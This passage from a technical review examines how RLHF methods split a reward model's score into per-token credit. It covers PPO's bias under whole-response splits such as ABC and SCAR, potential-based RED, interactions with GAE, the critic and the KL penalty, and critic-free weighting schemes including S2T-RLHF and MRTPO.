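When crediting token t, practical algorithms drop the rewards that came before it, which reduces noise. The usual justification is that an action can't affect earlier rewards, which is why *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls it pointless to credit an action with them.

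Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, works out what this justification requires. Take an earlier reward r_k, with k < t. If its value is already settled when the policy picks token t, it is a constant in the average over possible tokens, and

r_k Σ_y π_θ(y | s_t) ∇ log π_θ(y | s_t) = r_k ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y | s_t) = r_k ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. If r_k depends on the token, it can't move outside the sum, and the result is generally not zero. Siboni also gives a second derivation, which never introduces the earlier rewards. It writes the expected return as a sum of separate averages over prefixes, so it too requires each reward to depend only on the prefix that ends with its own token.

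*Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) splits the gradient into a part from past rewards and a part from the rewards still to come, and shows that the first part vanishes under the same condition. With whole-response credit, that first part is the error that PPO makes. Apart from the effects of clipping and an imperfect critic, PPO's update differs from the true gradient by

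−α Σ_t E[∇ log π_θ(y_t | s_t) · (C_1 + … + C_{t−1})]

The KL penalty and the part of the score paid at the end don't contribute. The first token has no earlier credits, so its term is zero. For any later token, PPO compares two choices, a and b, by

(true difference in average score) − α · (difference in the average credit for earlier tokens)

PPO's return for a token leaves out the credit given to earlier tokens, so PPO undervalues a token that raises that credit. If the omitted difference between two candidate tokens is large enough, PPO favours the wrong one. A perfect critic wouldn't correct this, because PPO trains the critic to predict the same incomplete returns.

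Published guarantees for PPO depend on the same condition. Holzleitner, Gruber and colleagues (2020) prove in *Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER* that a version of PPO converges to a local optimum, but they assume causality to derive its gradient.

### When PPO prefers the worse token

The simplest case has two tokens, and the first is always the same. The second is either A, which gives the response a score of 1.0, or B, which gives it 0.8. Suppose the split gives the second token 10% of the score if it is A and 90% if it is B:

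| Second token | Score | Reward for first token | Reward for second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The rewards add up to the score in both rows, so the best policy still writes A. But when PPO updates the second token, it counts only that token's reward, and B looks better by 0.62. If the policy currently chooses each token half the time, A gets an advantage of −0.31 and B gets +0.31, while the true advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. The reward of 0.9 for the first token has no effect because the policy has no other first token to choose.

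More training makes this worse, because PPO pushes the policy towards B whatever its current probabilities are. A KL penalty only determines where the policy stops. With β = 0.05 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the best policy would write A about 98% of the time. PPO would instead converge to a policy that writes A about once in 240,000 responses.

With ABC, the outcome can also depend on the arbitrary zero point of the score. Subtracting 0.9 from every score doesn't change the reward model's preferences or attention weights, but A now scores 0.1 and B scores −0.1. The rewards for the second token become 0.01 and −0.09, so PPO learns to write A.

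The 10% and 90% shares are invented, but exact Shapley values can also make PPO prefer the worse token. In the "not bad" example, SCAR gives "bad" a credit of −0.5. Suppose the policy can also write "not good", which scores −2, and "good" alone scores +2. The Shapley values are then −2 for "not" and 0 for "good". After "not", PPO prefers "good", with a reward of 0, to "bad", with a reward of −0.5, even though "not bad" scores 3 points more than "not good". Choosing "bad" instead of "good" raises the credit for "not" by 3.5 points, from −2 to +1.5, which is more than the 3-point difference in score.

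Uniform splitting also computes credit from the whole response, because each token's share depends on the final score and length. This can mislead PPO about when to stop. Suppose two responses share their first 49 tokens. One ends at token 50 with a score of 5, and the other ends at token 80 with a score of 4. From token 50 onward, the first response receives 5/50 = 0.1 and the second receives 31 × 4/80 = 1.55, so PPO favours the longer response despite its lower score. If the scores were −5 and −4, PPO would favour stopping early, although the longer response scores higher. ABC has the same problem if the reward model spreads its attention evenly.

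### Ways to keep the right ranking

Prefix credit avoids the error. If the first token alone has a prefix score of p, the RED rule from Li and colleagues gives A a reward of 1.0 − p and B 0.8 − p. The gap is 0.2 for any p, even if the reward model's prefix scores are badly wrong. The same holds in a longer response, because the rule subtracts the same prefix score for every choice of token t.

A second solution is to multiply every token's term by the full return, as in the exact formula. This is unbiased for any split that keeps the total score the same. However, the full return is R(x,y) plus the KL penalties however the score is split, so the update is the same as with the terminal reward.

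The expected potential from the ABC example suggests a third option. Another network could predict, from each prefix, how much credit its tokens will have received by the end of the response. Each token would then receive the change in that prediction, with the actual score replacing the prediction at the last token. In the example, "not" gets 0.12, "bad" gets 0.88 and "good" gets −2.12. Each credit depends only on the prefix, and the credits have the right totals and the right gap between "bad" and "good". However, this method requires training an extra network, and ABC's main attraction is that it doesn't.

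### How serious the error is likely to be

Whole-response credit sometimes keeps two choices in the correct order but shrinks the difference between them. With ABC, this happens if the attention weights stay the same whichever token the policy picks at position t. The difference PPO uses is then the true difference in score multiplied by the total weight on token t and everything after it, so the signal is weaker, especially near the end of the response. If 90% of the weight lies on earlier tokens, a 1-point improvement in the score counts as only 0.1.

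The weights can reverse which of two tokens PPO favors only if they depend on which token is chosen, though a small difference may be enough. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, average scores were between about 5.8 and 9.2. Suppose one token leads to an average score of 8.1 and leaves 50% of the weight for itself and later tokens, while another leads to 8.0 and leaves 51%. Their returns are then 4.05 and 4.08, so PPO favors the worse token. The difference in weights has to be systematic, because random variation averages out over many responses.

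Assigning part of the score to the end of the response reduces the error in proportion. Wu and colleagues defend P2T's undivided step reward on similar grounds, arguing that it limits how far attribution errors can disturb training. How much of the score must stay at the end depends on the case. PPO prefers A to B only if α is below about 0.24, but it prefers "bad" to "good" after "not" if α is below about 0.86. The α of 0.8 that Cao and colleagues used on two of their three tasks would be barely low enough in the second case.

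ABC and SCAR raised average rewards in the experiments, which is the best evidence that the error is tolerable. On film reviews, ABC's average reward kept rising as α increased to 1. Since the error grows in proportion to α, it can't have outweighed the benefits of denser rewards on that task. But an improvement over the terminal reward shows only the net effect, and a less biased split might have done better.

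The experiments are also a weak test of the length problem, because only one task allowed large differences in response length. Cao and colleagues limited film reviews to 16–24 tokens and summaries to 53, while responses in the helpfulness task could range from 8 to 256 tokens.

### Measuring the error

Researchers could measure the error directly, although the papers on ABC and SCAR report rewards and learning curves instead. They would take prefixes from the policy's own responses, try several likely next tokens after each prefix, and sample many continuations of each token. For each token, they would compute two averages across the continuations, one of the final score and one of the total credit from that token onward. They would then report how often the two averages rank a pair of tokens differently and, when the rankings agree, how much of the gap in average final score is preserved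 in the average credit.

Estimating the value of a prefix by averaging the final scores of sampled continuations takes many samples. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1, distinguishing averages that differ by 0.2 takes about 200 continuations per token. Ielanskyi and colleagues needed far fewer for mathematics problems, where the value of a prefix lies between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of their estimates fell below 0.1 after about five samples.

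A test that takes less compute uses the responses that PPO already generates. A researcher computes the policy gradient for each response twice, once with the full return and once with only the rewards from each token onward, then averages the difference over many responses. With RED, this average should approach zero as the number of responses grows. With ABC or SCAR, any difference that remains is the error, and its size and direction relative to the full-return gradient would show how much whole-response credit distorts the policy update.

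## How token rewards interact with the critic, GAE and the KL penalty

PPO doesn't apply token rewards to the policy directly. It first combines them with the KL penalty and the critic's predictions to get an advantage for each token. With a split score, one update has six steps:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. The splitting rule gives each token its share of the score.
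3. The algorithm subtracts each token's KL charge.
4. The critic predicts the return still to come from every prefix, and GAE turns the rewards and predictions into advantages.
5. Many implementations normalise the advantages. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation.
6. PPO updates the policy with these advantages and trains the critic on the observed returns.

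The critic matters most at step 4, where it can make a split score redundant or make it count twice.

### How far a reward reaches

With γ = 1, collecting the terms of the GAE formula by reward and by prediction gives

Â_t = [r_t + λr_{t+1} + λ²r_{t+2} + …] + (1 − λ)[V(s_{t+1}) + λV(s_{t+2}) + …] − V(s_t)

A reward that arrives k tokens later therefore counts with a weight of λ^k:

| Distance in tokens | Weight at λ = 0.95 | Weight at λ = 0.99 |
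|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 |
| 500 | less than 0.00000000001 | 0.007 |

With the terminal reward and λ = 0.95, the score gets 8% of the weight in the estimated return for a token 50 places before the end. The critic's predictions for the prefixes in between get the other 92%. If the critic is inaccurate, PPO trains the early tokens mostly on the critic's mistakes.

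Splitting the score shortens the distance. Suppose a 100-token response scores 3 and the critic still predicts zero everywhere. The advantages of the first and last tokens are then:

| Reward scheme | First token | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 0.02 | 3 |
| Uniform splitting | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Whole score paid at the first token | 3 | 0 |

Uniform splitting makes the signal at the first token about 32 times stronger, although it contains no information about which tokens mattered.

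The same decay can affect the critic's training. Many implementations train the critic towards Â_t + V(s_t), which in this example gives the first prefix a target of 0.02 under the terminal reward, although the response scored 3. The critic learns to predict the score near the end of the response first, and later updates extend this towards the start. Split rewards also shorten this process, which may partly explain the lower critic loss with ABC. Training the critic on the full observed return, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes, gives every prefix a target of 3 from the start of training.

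Schulman and colleagues tried both kinds of target and noticed no difference. But they tested on pole balancing and simulated robots, and the robots received a reward every hundredth of a second. The best values of λ were between 0.92 and 0.99 for pole balancing and between 0.96 and 0.99 for two-legged walking. RLHF uses similar values of λ but gives the score only once, at the end of the response. λ must be at least about 0.9986 for the score to keep half its weight at the first token of a 500-token response, and at least about 0.99997 for a reasoning model that writes 23,000 tokens.

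Setting λ to 1 removes the decay, so the distance no longer needs to be shortened, but it adds noise. How much the noise matters depends on the task. When Schulman and colleagues trained a simulated robot to stand up, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 gave roughly the same results.

### Exact advantages stay the same

In an appendix to the RED paper, Li and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping doesn't change the true advantages. Shaping lowers the average return after a token, Q(s,a), and the value of the prefix before it, v(s), by the same amount:

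Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and v′(s) = v(s) − Φ(s)

The advantage is the difference between them, so Φ(s) cancels. Schulman and colleagues gave the same argument in 2015.

Li and colleagues conclude that shaping allows faster convergence without changing the best policy, but the proof supports only the claim that the best policy stays the same. With exact advantages, RED wouldn't change PPO's updates, so any gain must come from the critic's errors, the way GAE weights them, or the noise from limited samples.

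GAE already redistributes the reward in ordinary PPO, so RED adds a second redistribution. Schulman and colleagues point out that the critic's error δ_t equals the shaped reward when V is the potential. GAE sums these shaped rewards with a steeper discount, λ, which reduces the noise from distant tokens.

### The prefix score as part of the critic

To prove that shaping is equivalent to changing the starting estimates, Wiewiora compares two Q-learning agents that go through the same experiences. Each keeps a table with an estimated return for every state and action. One receives shaped rewards, and the other receives the original rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. At each step, the two agents change their tables by the same amount. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between the entries for a state.

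Wiewiora's proof covers agents with tables, but a similar derivation works for PPO. Start with an unshaped reward r_t and a critic whose output is V + Φ, with Φ set to zero for finished responses. At γ = 1, the critic's error is

r_t + [V(s_{t+1}) + Φ(s_{t+1})] − [V(s_t) + Φ(s_t)]

Grouping the terms differently gives

[r_t + Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

which is the error of the critic V with shaped rewards. Since every δ_t is the same, so is every advantage, whatever the value of λ. The critic's training is the same too. Shaping lowers the return from token t onward by Φ(s_t), so V has to predict that much less, and the gap between target and prediction doesn't change.

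RED is thus equivalent to keeping the terminal reward and permanently adding αR(prefix) to the critic's output. The trainable part of the critic only has to learn the difference between a prefix's true value and its prefix score. This helps if the prefix scores capture sudden changes in value that the critic would take a long time to learn, but if the scores are noisy, the critic has to learn to cancel the noise. The equivalence doesn't extend to ABC or SCAR, which aren't potential-based.

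At λ = 1, the equivalence leaves RED very little to do. The advantage with α = 1 is then

Â_t = R(x,y) − R(s_t) − V(s_t)

apart from the KL terms, where R(s_t) is the prefix score. Only the first term depends on the token chosen, so RED changes nothing except the baseline to which PPO compares the score.

This also helps explain why RED tolerated the noise that Li and colleagues added to its token rewards. The noise at each token was as large as the typical variation of the rewards within the response, and the last token's reward offset the total noise. At λ = 0.95, the noise on nearby tokens gives each advantage an error about 3.2 times as large as the noise on one token. But the noise doesn't depend on which token the policy chose, so it averages out over many responses. A systematic error in the prefix scores wouldn't average out, and the critic would have to learn to correct it.

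### Starting the critic from the reward model

Ordinary PPO often begins with the same information that RED adds, because its critic is initialized from the reward model. InstructGPT established this standard, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The summarization reproduction in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, and Tulu 3 all follow it. Some developers instead initialize the critic from the supervised model and add a new, randomly initialized output layer.

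A critic copied from the reward model initially predicts R(prefix) for every prefix. By the derivation above, terminal rewards with this critic give the same initial advantages as RED with α = 1 and a critic that predicts zero. Using RED with the copied critic counts the prefix score twice.

The summary printed in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* provides real numbers. It ends with "leave me alone?", and the reward model outputs −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token. The critic's first errors would be:

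| Token | Terminal reward, critic at zero | Terminal reward, copied critic | RED, critic at zero | RED, copied critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alone | 0 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 4.20 |
| ? | 0 | 2.07 | 2.07 | 4.14 |
| End of sequence | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

The two middle columns are identical. In the last column, the errors at the two visible tokens double, and the error at the end shrinks.

Early in the summary, the reward model outputs around −5, although the final score is 0.65, so the copied critic and RED both start with poor forecasts. Their combined forecast would be around −10 because they both count the prefix score. The critic can correct this during training, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) starts training it before PPO begins. If RED's rewards are used during that stage, the critic learns the difference between the true value and the prefix score,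 which removes the double counting.

After the first update, the middle columns may differ. Changing one entry in Wiewiora's table doesn't affect the others, but a neural network's predictions all share the same weights. A copied critic can therefore lose the prefix scores it started with as it learns, whereas RED keeps adding them throughout training. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for Wiewiora's equivalence unrealistically strict, since the two agents must learn from the same sequence of samples.

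Whether RED beats ordinary PPO may therefore depend on how the critic is initialized. If the baseline's critic starts at zero, part of RED's gain could come from information that a critic copied from the reward model would also have provided. A fair test would train policies with and without RED for each kind of critic, four in total. If RED's lead disappeared when both critics started from the reward model, its main benefit would be a better starting point.

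*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, in a simple maze, how well a shaping reward works also depends on the agent's initial value estimates. With the ideal potential, the best actions have a shaped value of zero, and all other actions have negative values. If every estimate starts at zero, an untried bad action looks as good as the best one, and the agent has to try it to find out. Starting the estimates slightly below zero avoids this, because the best action's estimate rises above the others the first time the agent tries it.

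The derivation also casts doubt on Li and colleagues' explanation of the prompt score, R(x,∅), as an optimistic or pessimistic starting estimate that affects exploration. In Q-learning, the estimates determine which actions the agent tries. PPO instead explores by sampling from the policy, and the prompt score enters only the first token's reward, where it is the same whichever token is sampled.

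Their test of this idea may have had a side effect, because spreading the prompt score evenly over the response makes the amount still to come depend on the response's length. If the prompt score is −5, a policy that stops at token 50 receives −0.1 from token 50 onward, while one that continues to token 80 receives −1.9. PPO would therefore favour stopping when the prompt score is negative and continuing when it is positive. This could have contributed to the lower test score, though the nearly equal scores on the training prompts suggest that any harm was small.

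### The size of the KL penalty

Splitting the score makes each token's reward small enough to be comparable with its KL charge. A score of 3 over 60 tokens averages 0.05 per token. The charge depends on β and on how much more likely the policy makes the token than the reference model does:

| Setting | β | Charge for a token at twice its reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| RED, questions and summaries | 0.02 | 0.014 |
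| Typical RLHF | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| RED, helpfulness and harm | 0.1 | 0.069 |
| ABC, start of training | 0.2 | 0.139 |

The charge is zero when training begins, because the policy and the reference model are the same, and it grows as they diverge.

With the terminal reward and a poor critic, the KL penalty can dominate the advantages of early tokens. In the earlier example, a 100-token response has a score of 3 and the critic outputs zero. If β is 0.05 and the policy's log-probabilities exceed the reference model's by 0.1 per token on average, the penalties total 0.5 and the response's return is 2.5. At λ = 0.95, the first token's advantage contains only 0.02 from the score and −0.10 from the KL penalties, mostly those on nearby tokens. Lowering the score by 2 points would reduce this advantage by only 0.01. Splitting the score uniformly across the tokens raises its contribution to 0.60, which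 outweighs the −0.10 from the penalties.

An accurate critic removes this imbalance by predicting both the score and the later penalties. Without one, PPO's advantage estimate for each token depends mainly on the rewards and penalties within roughly the next 20 tokens. How the score is split then affects where the policy departs from the reference model, even though the best policy depends only on the total.

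The extreme case is a policy that weighs each token's own reward against its own charge and ignores the rest of the response. Li and colleagues give the formula for such a policy:

π(y_t | s_t) = π_ref(y_t | s_t) exp(r_t/β) / Z_t

where Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. They present it as the token-level form of the best policy, but it leaves out the later rewards. In the "not bad" example, take as the reference model the earlier policy that starts with "not" half the time. With β = 1 and RED's rewards, the formula gives "not" a probability of 88%. The best policy gives it 94%, because it takes into account that "not" usually leads to a good response.

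Li and colleagues use the formula to argue that direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, implicitly assigns credit to tokens. They cancel Z_t as if it depended only on the prompt, but it also depends on the tokens already written. The argument would hold if the prefix scores were the true values of the prefixes under the KL-penalised objective, since Z_t would then be 1 after the first token.

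Developers also rescale the score or adjust β. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) shifts and scales the reward model so that responses from the original policy have scores with mean 0 and variance 1, which gives β a similar meaning for different reward models. It either keeps β fixed or adjusts it during training to reach a chosen KL divergence. Chan and colleagues used an adjustable β for ABC, starting at 0.2. If a split moves the policy away from the reference model faster, an adjustable β rises. Two runs with the same settings can then end with different penalties and therefore different best policies, which is another reason to compare methods at equal divergence. The scale of the score may matter less in practice than in theory, since *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that PPO was quite robust to large differences in the range of reward-model scores.

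### Processing steps that change the total

PPO implementations often process rewards further, so the return can be wrong even when the token rewards add up to the reward model's score. Processing that is harmless when each response has one score can change the total when it applies to each token's reward.

Reward clipping is one of these steps. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* normalises and clips the rewards using their past mean and variance, then adds the KL penalty. On whole scores, clipping only limits the extremes. Suppose instead that it limits each token reward to between −1 and 1. A response with token rewards of 3, −1 and −1 has a total of 1, which clipping turns into −1. Another response with rewards of 0.8, 0 and 0 keeps its total of 0.8, so the worse response now has the higher return. Clipping the score before splitting it avoids this. (PPO's own clipping limits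 changes in the policy's probabilities and doesn't alter the rewards.)

Reward whitening subtracts the mean from all token rewards and divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean favours short responses if the mean is positive and long ones if it is negative. With a mean of 0.05 per token, subtraction reduces the total reward of a 50-token response from 5 to 2.5, and that of an 80-token response from 6 to 2. This also happens with a terminal reward if the whitening includes the zeros at the other tokens.

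Dividing by the standard deviation creates an extra problem for split rewards. If every response has 60 tokens and a score of 3, the standard deviation of the terminal rewards is 0.38. A split might have a standard deviation of 0.1. Whitening would then scale up the split rewards almost four times as much as the terminal rewards. If the algorithm adds the KL penalty afterwards, the run with split rewards behaves as if β were just over a quarter of its value in the run with terminal rewards.

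Normalising the advantages, as Tulu 3 does, is much safer. Dividing them all by the same number changes only the size of the update. Subtracting the same number from all of them doesn't change the update on average, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1.

In the ABC experiments, Chan and colleagues avoided these problems with rewards by turning off reward whitening, score scaling and score clipping, and by setting γ = 1.

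A discount γ below 1 also changes the total. Schulman and colleagues note that γ below 1 causes bias however accurate the critic is, whereas λ below 1 does so only if the critic is inaccurate. RED has a further problem because its rewards are plain differences between prefix scores, without the γ that potential-based shaping requires. The intermediate scores then don't cancel completely, and each leaves a reward of about 1 − γ times the prefix score. At γ = 0.99, a prefix score of −5 leaves a penalty of about 0.05 per token, before discounting. This is as large as the average reward in the 60-token example, and it encourages short responses. Li and colleagues also used γ = 1, so their experiments don't have this bias.

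A length penalty is meant to change the objective, but splitting the score can weaken it. With a penalty of 0.02 per token, an 80-token response loses 0.6 more than a 50-token one. If the penalty is included in the score before splitting, and ABC puts 90% of its attention weight on the first 49 tokens of both responses, only 0.06 of that difference counts in PPO's update for the choice of whether to stop at token 50. Subtracting 0.02 at each token after splitting the score preserves the full difference.

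Li and colleagues' published algorithm divides each response's contribution to the policy update by its number of tokens, as GRPO does. It does this with or without RED, so the division doesn't favour either side of their comparison.

Truncated responses need separate treatment. A response that hits the length limit has no end-of-sequence token, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that frequent truncation leads to unpredictable scores. Both Tulu 3 and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* use a penalty of −10. If an implementation of RED only assigns the differences in prefix score, a truncated response with a final prefix score of 0.5 and a prompt score of 0 has a return of 0.5 instead of −10. The last token must receive −10 minus the sum of the rewards already assigned to restore the intended total.

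Splitting the penalty for an unfinished response across its tokens would also be a mistake. If a penalty of 10 were split uniformly over 500 tokens, the last token would receive −0.02. PPO would then penalize the policy by 0.02 instead of 10 for not ending the response at the last position where it could. An implementation can avoid this by applying the whole penalty at the last token and splitting only the scores of finished responses.

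## Weighting a response's advantage when there is no critic

RLOO and GRPO have no critic, so they give every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose the policy answers a prompt four times, with scores of 5, 3, 2 and 2. RLOO subtracts the average of the other three scores from the first and gets an advantage of 2.67. GRPO subtracts the average of all four, divides by their standard deviation and gets 1.63.

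Splitting the score doesn't change this calculation, because the token rewards still add up to 5 and both methods use only the total. RED's total leaves out the prompt's score, but all four responses share that score, so it cancels. The differences reported for RED with RLOO must therefore come from some other use of the token rewards, or from chance.

A split would matter if each token received only the rewards from that token onward. RED would then change only the baseline, while ABC and SCAR would introduce the bias described earlier. Several newer methods instead leave the score whole and multiply the response's advantage A by a weight for each token:

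Â_t = w_t A, where the weights average to 1 over the response

Weights of 1 everywhere give ordinary GRPO or RLOO. Many versions also mix the two, again with a weight α:

Â_t = A[(1 − α) + αw_t]

The weights can come from many sources. Hu and colleagues derive them from the reward model's gradients, while *ARCA* uses how much the policy's fine-tuned adapter changes the hidden state at each token.

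*Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that an average weight of 1 preserves the scale of the policy gradient. An average weight of 1 preserves the average advantage, but the size of the update also depends on which tokens get the most weight. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability, so two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 50% have gradients of 0.01 and 0.5, which add up to 0.51. Weighting them by 1.5 and 0.5, which still average 1, reduces the sum to 0.265, so the update is about half as large.

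### S2T-RLHF: sentences first, then tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, apply this form to RLHF with an ordinary reward model. They argue that its score is too noisy to support precise credit for single tokens, so they divide the credit among sentences first:

1. The algorithm deletes one word from a sentence and scores the response again. It does this for up to three words per sentence.
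2. A regression finds an influence vector v_i for each sentence i, which predicts the change in score from the change in the sentence's embedding.
3. A solver looks for positive coefficients b_i such that u_i b_i = 1 for every sentence, where u_i = Σ_j (v_i · v_j) b_j. Sentence i's share is u_i divided by the sum over all sentences.
4. A small network reads the hidden state at each token and outputs a positive number. Dividing by the sentence's total gives the token's share of that sentence.
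5. The algorithm multiplies the two shares, divides by the average over the response to get w_t, clips extreme weights, and applies the mixture formula.

Step 3 adapts Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory that chooses the division with the largest product of the parties' gains. If the influence vectors are at right angles, each sentence's share is proportional to the length of its vector, so two sentences with vectors of length 3 and 1 get 75% and 25%. If each sentence has ten tokens that split its share equally, the tokens get weights of 1.5 in the first sentence and 0.5 in the second. A token's advantage always has the same sign as the response's. With α = 1, a response advantage of 2 becomes 3 for tokens in the first sentence and 1 for those in the second, and a response advantage of −1 becomes −1.5 and −0.5.

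The length of an influence vector measures how strongly a sentence affects the score, but not the direction of the effect. A sentence that lowers the score can therefore get most of the credit in a response that scores well overall.

The token network in step 4 learns together with the policy, from the same objective. With the objective as written in the paper, the network can reduce its loss on a good response by moving weight to tokens to which the policy already assigns high probability, whether or not those tokens affected the score. Chen and colleagues also tried training the network before the policy and then freezing it, but this didn't make training more stable. They attribute the method's stability to the limits on the weights rather than to what the network learns.

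### Stability and quality

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on Anthropic's dialogue data with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. Their formula works with a batch average as the baseline, but they used PPO and trained a critic, so they didn't test the method without a critic.

They measured stability by the average change in PPO's objective from one logged step to the next. The table also shows the KL divergence from the reference model late in training:

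| Method | Objective change, steps 0–1,000 | Objective change, steps 5,000–6,000 | KL, steps 5,000–6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 0.0052 |
| Token shares only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 |
| Sentence shares only | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.0062 |
| Both | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 |

The full method reduced the changes about elevenfold early in training, but only by about a third later. The reported variation is also large: the early average is 0.0010 ± 0.013. Part of the reduction may come from clipping, which lowers the average weight below 1 when it cuts a few very large weights. By other measures, the method was less steady than the terminal reward. Late in training, its model had moved further from the reference model and its scores varied more within a batch.

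In a single illustrative run with about three times the usual learning rate, the average rewards of ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while S2T-RLHF's did not.

GPT-4o-mini compared the trained policies' responses. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that S2T-RLHF won, followed by the percentage it lost:

| Policy | Against terminal reward | Against ABC | Against SCAR |
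|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.0–36.5 | 51.5–38.0 | 48.1–43.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1–28.4 | 50.9–31.8 | 45.6–35.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.8–29.8 | 50.9–31.5 | 46.3–35.6 |

S2T-RLHF's lead over the terminal reward is fairly consistent, but its lead over SCAR depends on the judge and the prompts. When a larger reward model judged the 9-billion-parameter policies, S2T-RLHF beat SCAR by only 45.8% to 44.1%. On four other sets of prompts, mostly about safety, it beat the terminal reward on all four but lost to ABC on two and to SCAR on one.

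The bargaining step seems to improve quality only a little. Replacing it with equal shares for every sentence lowered the win rate against the terminal reward from 53.3% to 51.4%. A training step took 21.2 seconds, compared with 11.7 for the terminal reward, 13.2 for ABC and 27.0 for SCAR. Most of the extra time went to scoring the altered sentences.

Chen and colleagues' theory doesn't fully match the method they tested. They attribute instability partly to the terminal reward pushing most tokens in a response in the same direction, and argue that splitting the reward prevents this. But their implementation multiplies one advantage by non-negative weights, so it still pushes every token in the same direction.

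### Separate weights for separate rewards

Training often combines several rewards, and a token may matter to only one of them. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each reward its own set of token weights. The method, MRTPO, uses verifiers instead of a reward model. In one task, the policy writes SQL database queries, and three verifiers check whether the response has the right format, whether the query runs, and whether it returns the right result.

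MRTPO starts from GDPO, a variant of GRPO that computes a separate group advantage A_k for each reward k before adding them up. To find the tokens relevant to a reward, the algorithm runs the policy over the finished response with two different prompts. One contains the information behind every reward, such as the required format, any error message and the correct query. The other omits the information for reward k. The relevance q_{k,t} is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the policy's two predictions at token t, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The weights and advantages are

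w_{k,t} = (1 − α) + α q_{k,t}/q̄_k

Â_t = Σ_k w_{k,t} A_k

where q̄_k is the average relevance over the response. The algorithm then divides all the advantages by a standard deviation computed over the batch. Zhai and colleagues set α = 0.5, so no weight falls below 0.5.

Suppose a query has the right format but selects the wrong column, and its advantage is +1 for format and −0.6 for the result. GDPO gives every token the sum, +0.4. If the wrong column has no relevance to the format and five times the average relevance to the result, MRTPO weights its format advantage by 0.5 and its result advantage by 3. Its advantage before the final division is then 0.5 × 1 + 3 × (−0.6) = −1.3. MRTPO can therefore penalise a bad token in a response whose total advantage is positive, but only because a separate reward gave a negative advantage. With a single reward, every token's advantage has the same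 sign as the response's.

Two safeguards limit the effect of unreliable weights. A warm-up raises α from 0 to 0.5 over the first ten training steps. A cap limits how much MRTPO changes the tokens' original uniform advantages. If the sum of the squared changes over the batch is larger than the sum of the squared uniform advantages, the algorithm scales the changes down until the two sums are equal. The cap applies to the whole batch, so an individual token's advantage can still change sign.

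The table shows average accuracy over several benchmarks, with standard deviations over three training runs for SQL and five for instructions:

| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, 3 billion parameters | 65.4 ± 1.2 | 67.3 ± 1.7 | 68.6 ± 0.2 |
| SQL, 7 billion parameters | 70.9 ± 0.3 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 73.2 ± 0.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen3-4B | 61.1 ± 0.3 | 61.4 ± 0.8 | 62.5 ± 0.3 |
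| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 ± 0.6 | 56.7 ± 0.8 | 57.4 ± 0.6 |

The average gains were 1.3 and 1.6 points for SQL, which had three rewards per prompt, and 1.2 and 0.7 points for instructions, which had 5 to 13. These averages don't support Zhai and colleagues' claim that the gain grows with the number of rewards, for which they cite improvements of 2.4 and 3.2 points on one instruction benchmark, IFBench.

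On a third task, in which the policy called software tools, MRTPO's final accuracy was only 0.1 to 1.6 points above GDPO's, but MRTPO learned much faster. After ten steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with MRTPO used the right format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% with GDPO.

Accuracy depended on which tokens received which weights. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, the 7-billion-parameter model's SQL accuracy fell from 73.2% to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO. With one set of weights shared across all three rewards, accuracy was 72.6%. Training steps took 10–20% longer than with GDPO.

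MRTPO needs each reward's criteria as text that it can add to a prompt or remove from it. An ordinary reward model's score comes with no such text, so the method doesn't apply directly to standard RLHF. MRTPO also assumes that sensitive tokens deserve more weight, which is open to dispute. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gives less weight to tokens that are more sensitive by its own counterfactual measure.

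### What positive weights guarantee

The average weighted update is

Σ_t E[w_t A ∇ log π_θ(y_t | s_t)]

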